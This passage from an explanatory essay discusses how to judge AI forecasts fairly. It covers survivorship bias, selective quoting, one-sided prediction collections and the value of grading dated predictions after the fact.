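If only successful forecasters get interviews, readers will mistake luck for foresight. Kokotajlo made far more than five predictions and explained his reasoning, so luck alone is a poor explanation for his success. But his record is still somewhat weaker evidence of foresight than it appears, because readers probably wouldn't have heard of the story if its predictions had failed.

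The choice of predictions matters as much as the choice of people. In 2021, one reader responded to Kokotajlo's story with a list of predictions written in half an hour. The reader predicted that by 2023 large pretrained models would displace earlier reinforcement learning research in interactive environments, because they needed less tuning and could generalise from fewer examples. Game-playing agents moved in that direction, though mostly after 2023. The same reader expected the best models to solve only about 40% of MATH problems in 2024, but AI had far exceeded that level by the end of 2023. Quoting either prediction alone would give a misleading picture of the reader's judgement.

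Older predictions of human-level AI look less reliable. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions with dates. They found that experts contradicted one another, and that expert forecasts resembled both non-expert forecasts and earlier forecasts that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Similarly, respondents to AI Impacts' surveys gave the same ten-year wait for a random computer game in both 2016 and 2022. However, the older predictions concern AI in general, and forecasts about a particular game are easier to make and check.

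Collections of predictions can also leave out one side. *2023 in AI predictions* recorded many forecasts that AGI would arrive within a few years. One reader asked why it included so few forecasts of slow progress. The compiler replied that long timelines seemed like the default and so might not have stood out, then added several. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, a list dominated by early dates will make forecasters as a group look much too hopeful, even if many people whose forecasts went unrecorded had expected a long wait.

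The best way to check forecasts is to record them before anyone knows the outcome and then grade all of them. *2025 in AI predictions* is part of a series whose compiler sets an email reminder to check each prediction when its date arrives. It marks several expired forecasts as false, including one that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2%. A goal without a date, such as OpenAI's for Universe, can't be marked false in this way, even though no agent has fully met it in ten years.
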